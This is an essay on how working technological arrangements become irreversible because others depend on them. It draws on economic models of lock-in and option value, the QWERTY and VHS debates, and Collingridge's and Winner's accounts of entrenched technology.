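# Systemic and Technical Irreversibility: When an Arrangement Cannot Be Undone Though Nothing Has Failed

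## What technical and systemic irreversibility mean

An arrangement is systemically irreversible when it works as its builders intended and engineers could switch it off piece by piece, but nobody is in a position to remove it because too many others rely on it. An arrangement here means the set of technologies, firms, contracts and institutions that together do a job for others, such as clearing card payments or supplying a city with water. We have to distinguish this condition from damage that nobody can repair and from costs that nobody wants to pay before we can tell whether an arrangement can really reach it while every part still works.

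A *component failure* occurs when a part of the arrangement does not do what its makers built it to do, such as when a server crashes or a valve sticks. *Technical irreversibility* holds when no known means could stop or remove a thing, or restore what it changed, even if nobody depended on it. *Systemic irreversibility* holds when people could stop or remove every part, but because others depend on the whole, no available actor or coalition can remove the whole within a stated time without losing more than it is willing to lose.

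Suppose a town's shops all take payment over one card network. Engineers could shut the network down by evening, but whether the town could live without it depends first on the *fallback*, meaning whatever can do the job once the network is gone, such as cash in the tills, staff who can handle it, or a rival system. It also depends on *switching costs*, which are what each user spends or loses by leaving, including retraining, new equipment and lost output. There may also be a *coordination barrier*, where all the shops would gain by leaving together but each would lose by leaving alone. Signing up with another card company would be *substitution*, because the shops would still depend on the same kind of arrangement. *Exit* would mean no longer depending on card networks at all. A town might manage substitution in a month but be unable to exit.

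"Technical" and "systemic" irreversibility are not an established pair of terms, and some writers use "technical" quite differently. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) uses a "technical" understanding of irreversibility to mean the economist's notion of a sunk cost, money that the spender cannot get back. In *Reflections on Irreversibility*, the environmental economist Fisher (2000) recalls critics who distinguished "technically" reversible decisions from "economically" reversible ones, where other goods can make up for what people have lost. The sense used above is closest to that in Fisher and Krutilla's (1983) *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, which calls a loss irreversible in this sense when no technical means of restoring the original exist.

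Failure and irreversibility are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| | Somebody can undo the result | Nobody can undo the result |
|---|---|---|
| **A component failed** | A brief outage: engineers restart the servers and service resumes | A burst dam: crews can rebuild the wall but cannot bring back the people who drowned |
| **No component failed** | A trial subscription: the customer cancels and returns to the old supplier | Published knowledge (technical): nobody can recall every copy or make readers forget. A payment network without a fallback (systemic): engineers could switch it off, but the town could not trade the next day |

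No parts are broken in the bottom row. Accidents can also happen while every part works, but that doesn't determine whether anyone can undo the result.

### Definitions in the literature

Economists came to study irreversibility through decisions about land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined an authority that must either preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. Sunstein's account of their argument calls the clearing "effectively" irreversible. The qualifier is needed because redwoods grow back, although the old forest cannot return within a time that matters to anyone now alive. Fisher and Krutilla point out that clear-cutting a mature forest can remove the results of centuries of ecological succession. Fisher later added that hardy grasses may take over the cleared ground and prevent the original mix of species from returning even after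 centuries.

So the founding example is technically reversible, at least roughly and in the very long run, and irreversible for practical purposes. It is a useful precedent for treating irreversibility as a practical matter, but not for systemic irreversibility, because the obstacle is the time trees take to grow and nobody depends on the cleared land staying clear. Claude Henry published a matching result in the same year, showing that irreversibility is a reason to hold back when a choice's future benefits are uncertain and the decision-maker may learn more about them. Fisher and Krutilla built their later model on both papers.

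Economists who study investment use "irreversible" for something far more ordinary. Pindyck (1990) writes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending is largely irreversible because the firm cannot disinvest and the money is sunk. Fisher and Krutilla contrast a manufacturer who misjudges this month's output, and corrects it on the next run, with one who builds too large a factory and has to live with it. They treat the second mistake as serious for the investor but usually negligible for the economy. Sunstein extends the idea to cars and office computers, which resell for well below what the buyer paid. By this definition, nearly every arrangement is irreversible once the first payment is made, so the definition is a poor guide to dependence. A firm can walk away from money it has already spent, whereas the shops stay in the card network because of what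 would happen to them if they left.

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, offers a scale in place of a yes or no. He defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore the functional performance of a system, and ranks cases from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. Three variables fix the position of a case:

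- the duration of the impacts;
- the revoking cost, meaning what it takes to undo the action, which changes with time;
- substitutability, which depends on whether people value the thing for its function or for being that very thing.

The last variable distinguishes the card network from the redwoods. Hardly anyone values a card network for its own sake, so a fallback that does the same job reverses the change completely. But nothing completely reverses the change for someone who wanted that particular forest. On Verbruggen's scale, a systemically irreversible arrangement would fall around rigidity or preclusion, short of the absolute end.

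Revoking costs also fall on particular people, so a change is always reversible or irreversible *for* someone. If a village's topsoil washes away, new soil will form only over geological time, which is too slow to help the farmers. A national government with money and machinery might restore the fields within a few seasons, in which case the erosion is irreversible for the village but reversible for the state. Losses can also compound. A village that has lost its income can afford fewer repairs, so it can no longer fix damage that it could have fixed last year, even though the damage has not grown.

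Much of the scientific literature does not define irreversibility or reversibility. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, started from 14,705 database records, checked the full text of 996 articles and found 91 in which one of the two concepts was important to the argument. Of those 91, 74.7% gave no definition, even though more than half used irreversibility or reversibility as a main criterion of analysis. Another 319 articles used the words only in passing, and 38.1% of these attached them to a warning. The review covers natural scientists writing about environmental change. It left out research on combined social and ecological systems and did not search for synonyms such as "irretrievable", so the percentage without definitions is not direct evidence about economists or students of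 technology. The criticism of those fields rests on individual judgement. Verbruggen finds the terms poorly defined in writing on decision-making, and Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, said much the same about public health, medicine and environmental protection.

Even explicit definitions of irreversibility differ. Buhr and colleagues compare two from glossaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In the Fifth Assessment Report, a disturbed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the system took to reach that state. In the Sixth, recovery must take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". Suppose an ice sheet shrinks over 1,000 years and would need 1,100 to regrow. The loss hardly qualifies as irreversible under the older definition, but it clearly does under the newer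 one for anyone planning a century ahead. Buhr and colleagues call the newer usage relative and contrast it with a categorical usage, reserved for events such as extinction that cannot be reversed on any time scale.

Researchers also disagree about whether to call *hysteresis* irreversible. Hysteresis is a change that persists after its cause has gone, so that return needs more than undoing the cause. The climate scientist Tim Lenton calls this irreversible in a 2014 definition that the review reproduces. Some ecologists use the word only when no return is possible, and one group studying ice used "permanently irreversible" to mark the difference. The closest equivalent in human affairs is *lock-in*, which economists have modelled at length. In lock-in, a choice persists because earlier adoption has made the alternatives less attractive. Both terms imply that reversing a change is harder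 than making it, but not that it is impossible.

### The dependence test

The obstacle is technical if nobody could remove the arrangement even if no one depended on it. Otherwise, the obstacle is systemic.

Published knowledge does not go away under this test. If everyone lost all use for a published chemical synthesis, copies would still sit on shelves and disks, and chemists would still remember it. The card network would go away easily. If every shop and customer had another way to pay, the operators could turn off the machines the same night.

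Two cases from Fisher and Krutilla illustrate technical irreversibility. The United States reserved Yellowstone, with its geysers, as a national park. If the country ever badly needed the geothermal energy underneath, they write, no technical constraint would stop it from reversing that decision, since a legislature can repeal a law. Suppose instead that it had built power stations there and drawn off the superheated water. The underground pressure would fall, the geysers would stop erupting, and no later decision to "restore" the park could bring Old Faithful back. The first decision would still be reversible, and the second irreversible, even if there were no visitors or electricity consumers.

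A "yes" on this test shows that the obstacle is not technical, but it does not show that dependence keeps the arrangement in place. An owner may be taking legal action to block the removal of something its users could easily give up, or the users may simply like it. A claim of systemic irreversibility therefore also needs evidence that some actor wants the arrangement gone and is stopped by the harm that removal would do to those who rely on it.

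Many real cases contain both obstacles. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of a dam that a society regrets building in fragile country. Removing the wall is easier than restoring the valley. The reservoir's banks soak up water while it is full and may slump and slide when the level drops, as happened at the Brownlee Reservoir above Hells Canyon in the western United States. A muddy river also drops its sediment in the still water behind the wall. Once the dam is gone, the valley floor has a different base of soil and rock, which will support a different community of plants and animals.

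If a city drinks from the reservoir and has long since filled in its wells, the test gives different answers for the wall and the valley. If nobody drank the water, a demolition crew could remove the wall, so the obstacle to removing it is systemic. Even then, nobody could put back the old valley floor, so that obstacle is technical. New wells or a pipeline from another river would end the city's dependence on the reservoir but would not restore the valley. The obstacles also interact, because more sediment settles behind the wall every year that the city spends building its new supply. An estimate that counted only the demolition or only the pipeline would be too low.

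### Is it only high cost under another name?

Sceptics can object that enough money would replace the city's water supply, so "systemically irreversible" just means "expensive". This objection is as old as the economics of irreversibility. Fisher recalls that when he and John Krutilla first argued in the 1970s that irreversibility mattered, some colleagues replied that everything is irreversible, because time does not run backwards, while others replied that nothing is, because enough technique and resources can reverse any decision or at least buy a substitute for what it destroyed. The second reply made irreversibility an "empty box", and Fisher thinks it was perhaps the dominant view among economists. Sunstein offers a milder version, that irreversibility may be a matter of degree and the useful question is how much reversal would cost.

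Fisher answered that some losses have no good substitute. People value the Grand Canyon for itself, and no imitation will satisfy those who care that it is the real one. Coal burned in a power station is also gone for good, but other coal, other fuels or renewable sources can generate the same electricity. This argument is persuasive for canyons but gives little help with payment networks and water supplies, which, like coal, people want for what they do. Where a substitute could do the job, the sceptic is right that the remaining issue is cost.

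Whether leaving has a high cost depends on who leaves. Suppose that the town has 100 shops. Each would save £10 a month if all of them dropped the card network together, but would lose £50 a month by dropping it alone. Leaving is therefore costly for a shop acting alone, though it would save the whole group £1,000 a month. This is why "high cost" cannot replace a description of who is able to act with whom. The word "available" covers this in the definition of systemic irreversibility, because a coalition of all 100 shops would solve the problem only if someone could assemble it.

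The sceptic's point means that a claim of systemic irreversibility has to specify an actor, a period and a cost limit. Nobody could check the claim that "the town cannot give up cards", because it specifies none of these. A checkable version is "No shop acting alone can give up cards within a year for less than £20 a month", which a single shop would refute by giving up cards within a year and losing only £15 a month. Specifying these terms also weakens the argument that everything is irreversible, since the passing of time is not an arrangement that some actor is trying to remove. The definition does not require a natural line between reversible and irreversible. Buhr and colleagues observe that in ecosystem management, too, "irreversible" may express a judgement that effects are too costly for the people involved to reverse.

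An advocate can still choose terms that make a claim of irreversibility true, because almost any arrangement is irreversible for an actor with little enough time and money. It matters little if one shopkeeper cannot undo an arrangement over a weekend, but it would be alarming if a national government could not undo it in ten years at any price its voters would accept. The claim's importance therefore depends on how far the terms can be relaxed before it becomes false. The phrase "a cost it would bear" needs similar care, because willingness is harder to observe than ability. A government that says it cannot leave an arrangement may mean that it would rather spend the money on something else.

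### The value of waiting

When a step is hard to take back, there is a case for learning more before taking it, and economists can calculate what the chance to learn is worth. Arrow and Fisher call this *quasi-option value*. Fisher and Krutilla call it option value and define it as the gain from being able to learn about future benefits that development would preclude, provided that one does not develop now. Suppose that logging a forest is worth 60, this year or next, and that keeping it will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. If the authority in charge will never learn which, it compares 60 with an average of 50 and logs. If it will know by next year, it can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth 100 and log it if it is worth nothing. Its expected result is half of 100 plus half of 60, which is 80. The difference of 20 is the quasi-option value, and it exists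 only because logging is irreversible and the information will arrive. If a logged forest could be restored instantly at no cost, the authority could log today and correct any mistake next year.

The argument favours waiting only when waiting keeps the choice open. Sunstein stresses that every option may be irreversible in some way. Money spent on cutting greenhouse gas emissions cannot be recovered if warming proves mild, but if warming is worse, the gases emitted during a delay will stay in the air for centuries. In a two-period model by Fisher and Urvashi Narain, equipment that is harder to convert to other uses is a reason to invest less at first, provided the risk of catastrophe is fixed. If the risk rises with the stock of gases, the effect could go either way. When a city is replacing its wells with a reservoir, delay does little harm before the wells are filled in, and it preserves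 the fallback. Afterwards, each year of delay leaves more households dependent on the reservoir and fewer working engineers who know how to run the pumps.

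## Formal models: how sound choices produce an arrangement nobody can leave

Dependence like the city's on its reservoir can reinforce itself, because each new user gives the next one a reason to join. Economists have modelled this feedback since the 1980s. Their models show that people who make sensible choices and have working equipment can end up in an arrangement none of them can leave. This result depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

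### Arthur's two technologies

The best-known model is by the economist and engineer Brian Arthur. He set it out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The paper went through 14 rewrites in between, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper.

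Arthur introduces the idea with an island where all the cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, it becomes the safer choice, and soon everyone drives on it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, the winning side isn't necessarily better, and small payments to individual drivers probably wouldn't persuade them to switch.

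In the formal model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time as their old machines wear out, so they cannot wait. Each buyer knows what both technologies currently offer, takes the better one and keeps it. Half the buyers, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Arthur's main case has *increasing returns*, meaning that each sale of a technology makes it more valuable to the next buyer, for example because its makers learn from experience. An encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, gives network effects as another source of increasing returns. A railway, for instance, benefits more from a track gauge when more of its connecting lines use it.

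| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| **R-type buyer** | aR + gR × nA | bR + gR × nB |
| **S-type buyer** | aS + gS × nA | bS + gS × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of earlier buyers of technologies A and B. The a and b terms are what A and B would be worth with no earlier buyers, and the g terms are the value each earlier sale adds. R-types start out preferring A because aR is larger than bR, and S-types start out preferring B because bS is larger than aS.

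An S-type abandons its natural preference for B and buys A when A's lead, nA − nB, rises above (bS − aS)/gS. From then on both types buy A, so the lead can only grow. Likewise, every later buyer chooses B once nA − nB falls below (bR − aR)/gR, which is negative. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, describes such a threshold as a point of no return.

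Suppose A and B are card terminals, with invented numbers. With no earlier sales, an R-type shop would value A at £20 a month and B at £11, and an S-type shop would value them the other way round. Each earlier sale of a terminal adds £2 to its value for the next buyer. An S-type shop therefore buys A once A is five sales ahead, because the £10 added by this lead outweighs the shop's £9 preference for B. Shops buy when their old machines break, and either type is equally likely to be next, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each sale. The order of these breakdowns decides which terminal gets five ahead first, but one eventually will, after 25 sales on average, and every later shop, of either type, will then buy it.

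A subsidy soon loses its effect. If 20 more shops buy terminals after A gets five ahead, A's lead is 25. It would then take more than £41 a month to persuade an S-type shop to buy B, and more than £59 to persuade an R-type. A £10 subsidy would change nothing, but a £60 subsidy would win every sale for B. After 30 sales, B would be five ahead and would keep the whole market without the subsidy. Arthur warns that a government trying to balance road and rail faces this problem, because small subsidies will not revive the mode that has fallen behind and large ones will drive out the other.

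These results depend on returns that keep increasing. Arthur notes that if the benefits of learning run out, two technologies can share the market. If popularity makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric dams use up the best sites, buyers turn to whichever technology is behind and neither takes over.

The model also omits exit. Buyers keep what they bought, and later sales do not affect them. The market loses the ability to replace A with B, which is a failure of substitution. To study exit, we need a model in which users who leave lose something because others stay.

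### A worked example with three sectors

Suppose a country's markets, infrastructure and security services all take the time from one company's signal. Banks use it to put trades in order, power companies to keep the grid in step, and the police to synchronise their radios. The signal is accurate and has never failed, but the company has become expensive and powerful, and all three sectors would like to be rid of it. Each can fall back on its own clocks and the technicians who run them.

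A sector's gain from leaving is:

h − s − m × (number of other sectors still inside)

A sector that leaves gains h from being free of the company. It pays s to switch to the fallback and run it, plus m to deal with each sector that still uses the signal, for example by converting records. A sector that stays gets zero, whatever the others do. Let h be 6 and m be 2.

| | Fallbacks in good order (s = 3) | Fallbacks decayed (s = 7) |
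|---|---|---|
| **One sector leaves alone** | −1 | −5 |
| **Two leave together** | +1 each | −3 each |
| **All three leave together** | +3 each | −1 each |

When the fallbacks work, the sectors face a coordination barrier, and each stays as long as it expects the others to stay.

Now suppose the signal works so well that nobody uses the fallbacks. Managers do not replace technicians who retire, and the clocks go out of date. Each saving is sensible, since spending on unused clocks appears to buy nothing. Eventually s reaches 7, and even a perfectly coordinated departure would leave every sector worse off.

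Coordination barriers and fallback decay are two grades of systemic irreversibility. With a coordination barrier, some coalition of sectors would gain by leaving, but nobody has assembled it. With fallback decay, no coalition of sectors would gain by leaving, so an agreement among them is useless until somebody restores the fallbacks. Engineers could have switched off the signal at any point, and no part of it failed.

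The change from one grade to the other can be gradual. If s is below 2, any sector can profit by leaving on its own. Up to 4, two sectors must leave together to profit, up to 6 all three must, and above 6 leaving is never profitable. If s starts at 3 and rises by half a point a year, two sectors can leave together at a profit for the first two years, and all three can for the first six. Nothing breaks when either period ends, so the sectors might not notice.

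Lowering s back to 3 would restore the joint gain of 3 each, and the whole plan would leave each sector better off if rebuilding used up less than that gain. However, a sector that rebuilds its fallback while the others do nothing would again lose 1 by leaving alone. The sectors therefore have to coordinate on both rebuilding and leaving, unless one of them can get its own s below 2.

The example proves only that the condition is possible, and slightly different numbers would remove it. With m at 1 instead of 2, and s at 3, a sector leaving alone would gain 1, so there would be no barrier. In general, this three-sector barrier exists only when h is larger than s but smaller than s + 2m. Anyone who claims that a real arrangement is in this position needs evidence about all three quantities, including how much a leaver would lose because the others stayed.

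### Multiple stable states and hysteresis

When s is 3, the example has two stable states, one with every sector inside and one with every sector outside. In either state, no sector would gain by changing its position alone. The economic historian Paul David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), uses "lock-in" to mean that a system enters a region around a stable state and can leave that region only if an outside force or shock moves it. He cautions against reading Arthur's phrase about lock-in by historical events too literally. The events determine which stable state people end up in, but the incentives they face there keep them in it.

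Two stable states can produce hysteresis. Suppose s consists mostly of running costs, so sectors already outside pay it too. All three sectors start outside with s at 5, and each is better off by 1 than it would be inside. Then a shortage of technicians pushes s up to 7, and all three sign up for the signal. When the shortage ends, s returns to 5, but no sector leaves, because one leaving alone would now lose 3. The cost s would have to fall below 2 before any sector left on its own. When s is between 2 and 6, whether the sectors are inside or outside depends on their history.

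One way to measure irreversibility is by the probability that the earlier state will return within a given period. In Arthur's model with steadily increasing returns, that probability is zero for any period once one technology has crossed its threshold, because the model contains no later shocks. Real arrangements do face shocks. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that a scandal or a new law leads users to abandon the timing signal together. The chance that they abandon it is then about 40% within ten years and 92% within fifty. If decaying fallbacks cut the yearly chance to 0.5%, those figures fall to about 5% and 22%.

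The yearly probability is hard to estimate because a new arrangement has no record of departures. Change can also come from an unexpected direction. David cites American telecommunications, where microwave transmission undermined existing regulation in the 1950s and eventually led to the break-up of AT&T. He adds that such changes do not show that inefficient arrangements never persist, because such disruption does not reach every part of the economy all the time.

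### Why reforming one sector can fail

Institutions can hold each other in place even when the people who run them have no direct dealings. *Institutional complementarity* means that a rule in one area works better when a matching rule exists in another. In the standard model, by the economist Masahiko Aoki, two groups each choose between two rules, and each group's best choice depends on what the other does. There can then be two stable combinations, and a country may end up with the worse one because of its history.

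Suppose courts accept only records stamped by the company's signal, so power companies use the signal. Each side values this combination at 2. If the courts accepted records from other clocks and the power companies used their own clocks, each side would get 3. If only one side changes, both get zero, because either the courts reject the power companies' records or the courts have prepared for records that nobody produces. A reformer who changes only the court rules will see things get worse, and may blame the new rules when the problem is that the power companies have not yet switched to their own clocks.

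With only two institutions, a patient reformer can still succeed, because if the courts keep their new rules, the power companies can raise their result from zero to 3 by following. Reform is much harder when many institutions match each other. Insurers may set premiums by the signal, colleges may train technicians to use it, and regulators may inspect for it. If the courts then change, the power companies have one reason to switch and several to stay, and the courts come under pressure to change back. Reform of a single sector can therefore fail even when reforming all of them would suit everybody.

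Sometimes one group does better under the old combination and the other does better under the new one. The obstacle is then a conflict of interest, and the outcome may depend on which group has the power to impose its rule. Better coordination would not help, because the group that benefits from the old combination does not want to leave it.

### Why does nobody profit from fixing it?

A serious objection from economists is that if people would gain by leaving an arrangement, somebody should be able to make money by organising their departure. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* develops this point into a test for claims about *path dependence*, which means that an outcome depends on the course of earlier events.

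Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left once and then does so for life. In the second, people come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. In the third, people fail to reach a better outcome even though it is, or once was, both known and feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third as an avoidable market error, and they think it is rare.

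An improvement is "feasible" here only if its benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of bringing people together. In the three-sector example, a joint departure with good fallbacks is worth 9 in total. If organising it would cost 10, there is no feasible improvement and no error. If it would cost 5, an organiser could create a surplus of 4 and keep part of it. Liebowitz and Margolis expect people to notice such opportunities and invent new contracts or institutions to take advantage of them.

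Liebowitz and Margolis apply this reasoning to a simple table in Arthur's 1989 article in which all buyers are alike. The first buyer gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B would be better for everyone if more than 30 people adopted it and all users shared the benefits of its growth. They argue that if all the buyers know the table and expect many others to buy, they may all choose B from the start. If nobody knows the table, choosing A is not an avoidable error, because an avoidable error requires somebody who knows that B is better but fails to profit from knowing it. An owner of B could profit by paying the first users to adopt it and recovering the money from later ones, as a landowner might offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new town. Arthur's 1983 model rules this out by assuming that nobody owns the technologies.

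This is a good criticism of the assumption, but it does not show that knowledge alone is enough. A buyer who expects everyone else to choose A gets at least 10 by joining them and 4 by choosing B alone, so fully informed buyers could also settle on A. Arthur found that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse. Whether they do depends on what people expect, which a confident owner with money to spend can influence.

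#### The keyboard and the video recorder

The QWERTY typewriter keyboard is a disputed example. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 so that the typing bars would jam less often. Employers then bought QWERTY machines, typists learned on them and teachers taught them. The rival Dvorak keyboard appeared in 1932 and was reportedly 35% faster. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that typists and employers were free to choose, yet events "long forgotten" still governed their behaviour. Dvorak machines were hard to find because few people had trained on them, and this scarcity in turn kept others from training.

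David also repeated a claim that typists would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that this makes the story one about an avoidable error, and they say their 1990 study showed that the keyboard's history does not support that story. The ten-day figure is hard to believe in any case, since an employer who could recover the cost so quickly would hardly need to wait for other employers to switch. Even if Dvorak is better, QWERTY is a poor example of systemic irreversibility, because one typist can change layouts without depriving anyone else of a keyboard.

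The history of the video recorder seems to support the critics even more. People often describe VHS as an inferior format that beat Sony's Betamax through luck, and both IIASA and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* give versions of that story. Liebowitz and Margolis report that Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS machines went on sale there in 1977. The first VHS machines could record for four hours and Betamax for two, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Magazine tests of picture quality did not consistently favour either format.

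An early lead does not guarantee lock-in, and buyers can desert the leader for a product they prefer. But VHS overtook Betamax when the home video market was only about two years old, mainly by winning new customers. Its success is therefore weak evidence that people can dismantle an arrangement after others have spent decades building their work around it.

#### David's reply

David replied that the test rules out nearly all cases by definition. If everyone knows that they would gain by leaving, even after paying for the negotiations, the move and the guarantees, rational people will already have left, so cases that meet the test will be "as scarce as hens' teeth". The cases that fail it can still matter, because the cost of organising an escape may be large and a different choice at the start might have avoided it.

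David also thinks economists are wrong to look for one spectacular error. People notice problems and patch them, so an arrangement rarely becomes bad enough to look like a disaster. Before the year 2000, companies paid to repair software that might misread the new date. The repairs counted as productive investment, but David suggests that some of this kind of spending is the delayed cost of earlier decisions. He thinks the largest losses are likely to come from technologies and institutions deeply embedded in many activities at once. Those losses are also the hardest to assess, because economists would have to work out how the whole economy would have developed without those technologies and institutions.

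The two sides differ mainly over whether lock-in is a mistake, but systemic irreversibility does not require a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis accept, in their definition of first-degree path dependence, that a path can be the best available and still be costly to leave. Their objection therefore applies differently to the two grades of systemic irreversibility.

This objection is strongest against the coordination barrier, where a joint gain remains unclaimed. Anyone who says that such a barrier exists should be able to explain why no organiser has claimed the gain. Perhaps nobody can enforce the promises, a law forbids the agreement, or the talks would cost more than they would yield. Without such an explanation, it is reasonable to suspect that the users are content where they are.

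It has little force against fallback decay. When s is 7, an organiser has no joint gain to collect, and the sectors are right to stay. The sectors may still have made an avoidable error earlier, when s was 3, if they could have foreseen what would happen to their clocks and agreed to maintain them for less than it was worth. An economist who applies the test to the present situation may by then correctly find nothing to improve.

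### How to break the barrier

A conditional contract can solve the coordination problem. Suppose that, with s at 3, each sector promises to leave on a certain date if at least one other sector promises the same. Signing carries no risk, because a sector that signs alone does not have to leave. If two sectors sign, each of them gains 1, and if all three sign, each gains 3. The contract needs a court or regulator to enforce it, and the parties have to agree on what counts as leaving. Laboratory experiments have tested how well people coordinate. The retirement of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, was a very large coordinated departure.

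A subsidy can work without any agreement. If a government pays one sector slightly more than 1, that sector gains by leaving first. The second sector would then gain 1 by following, and the third would gain 3. The government can stop paying once the others have left. If it waits until s has risen to 5, the first sector needs more than 3 and the second more than 1, so the total cost rises from just over 1 to just over 4. Delay also made the subsidy more expensive in the market for card terminals.

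A mandate removes the need for the sectors to trust each other, because the law sets one date for all of them. It also removes their chance to refuse, which is a problem if the government has misjudged the costs. If officials believe that s is 3 when it is really 7, their mandate will leave every sector worse off by 1.

A large actor can do some of this alone. If the government runs both the infrastructure and the security services, it can withdraw them together when s is 3 and gain 1 on each, after which the markets have good reason to follow. The landowner in Liebowitz and Margolis's argument does something similar, and can afford to attract the first firms because the later ones will repay the cost. The arrangement is therefore less secure when one owner controls enough of its users than when ownership is scattered.

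Once the fallbacks have decayed, a contract or a single owner can only spread the loss, and a subsidy has to cover it, unless somebody rebuilds them first. David recommends that governments act earlier, by gathering information and keeping options open for longer than impatient market participants would, rather than by picking winning technologies. He accepts that some people will have to wait longer to benefit from the new technology. In the example, this could mean paying the technicians to maintain clocks that nobody currently needs. The payments would preserve a possible joint gain of 9, but no sector has much reason to make them alone while it expects the other two to stay with the signal.

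## Historical and philosophical accounts of entrenched technology

Formal models usually start from an assumption about how hard a system is to leave. Historians, sociologists and philosophers of technology have asked where that difficulty comes from, often by studying how cars and power grids developed and what grew up around them. They broadly agree that a working system becomes harder to remove as other things adjust to it. They disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from the harm removal would do to users and how much from resistance by people who profit from the system.

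### Collingridge and the dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His *dilemma of control* is that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problem of leaded petrol. Now that the harm is obvious, change is difficult.

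The philosopher Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains the loss of control over a technology through *entrenchment*. Once other technologies have adjusted to it, changing it means changing many of them too. A city that has grown up around cars has shops on its outskirts, schools too far away to walk to and ambulances that need wide roads. A car is as easy to switch off as it was in 1908, but the city would have to change all of these to do without cars.

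Planners can also create dependence while trying to guard against shortages. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle" in electricity supply. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast demand generously and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which seems to confirm the forecast. Each time, expanding the existing system looks safer than investing in efficiency or local generation.

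Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct. A decision is highly *corrigible* if they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the damage it does is small and soon repaired. A related aim is to stay flexible by keeping several technical options open. Many small generating units are more flexible than a few very large ones, although they may lose economies of scale. Collingridge's warning signs were long construction times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

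Croy objects that this advice requires the foresight that Collingridge says we lack. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, or the problem so urgent that a less flexible solution is worth the risk. Croy would therefore have people develop some correctable options, without requiring every technology to be correctable.

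This objection weakens the remedy, but part of it still works. A planner can see that a power station will take ten years to build without knowing what harm it will do. Collingridge's warning signs can therefore help the planner identify which option would be easier to abandon, but not decide how much that advantage is worth.

Genus and Stirling make a different criticism, that Collingridge says little about power. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say but did not explain how to identify them or how they could influence stronger interests. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change, which may require rapid, large-scale change.

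At its most extreme, the dilemma implies that adequate control is impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that experience refutes this. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then made them cleaner. Advocates of control often lose at first, but their case gets easier to win as the harm grows and engineers show that controls work. The article cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused 23,600 deaths in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after the government tightened its controls.

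These are successes in controlling a technology, which is easier than removing it. Coal power was killing fewer Americans by 2010, but they still depended on it. Tighter controls can prolong an arrangement by removing a reason to leave it.

### What happens when somebody pulls out a link

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Winner (1977) borrowed the word *apraxia* from medicine, where it means an inability to perform coordinated movements. He used it for the condition in which one important link in a technical system stops functioning and the whole system halts or falls into chaos. His examples are the blackout on the American East Coast in 1965, which was an accident, and the energy crisis after the Middle East war of 1973, which was deliberate. In 1973, exporters held back oil from wells that still worked, and countries that relied on it suffered much as they would have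 if the wells had failed.

The prospect of apraxia affects people's behaviour even if apraxia never happens. Winner says this prospect creates a moral imperative to keep every major system running, so any tampering by non-experts seems malicious. This plausibly explains why fallbacks decay unnoticed, since people can't check whether the old equipment still works if they aren't allowed to switch the system off, even briefly.

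Winner also warns against confusing dependence with interdependence. A household may depend on its electricity company, but losing one household would barely affect the company. He thinks that in most modern systems, only the centre can act independently, whereas in the earlier three-sector example every sector was in the same position. If Winner is right, the claim that "nobody can leave" may hold for every household but not for the company or the government that regulates it.

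Both of Winner's examples were sudden, so they are poor evidence about a withdrawal planned over ten years. He nevertheless called the reassuring idea that people can tear down a technology whenever they like "almost pure fantasy". In practice, he wrote, societies keep adding new technologies and only gradually discard some of the old ones.

He proposed learning more through experiments, an approach he called "epistemological Luddism". A group would agree to do without a chosen technology for a while, record the needs and discomforts that emerged, and then decide whether to bring it back. He ruled out anything that would endanger people. He also suggested that societies could decline to repair some systems when they break down.

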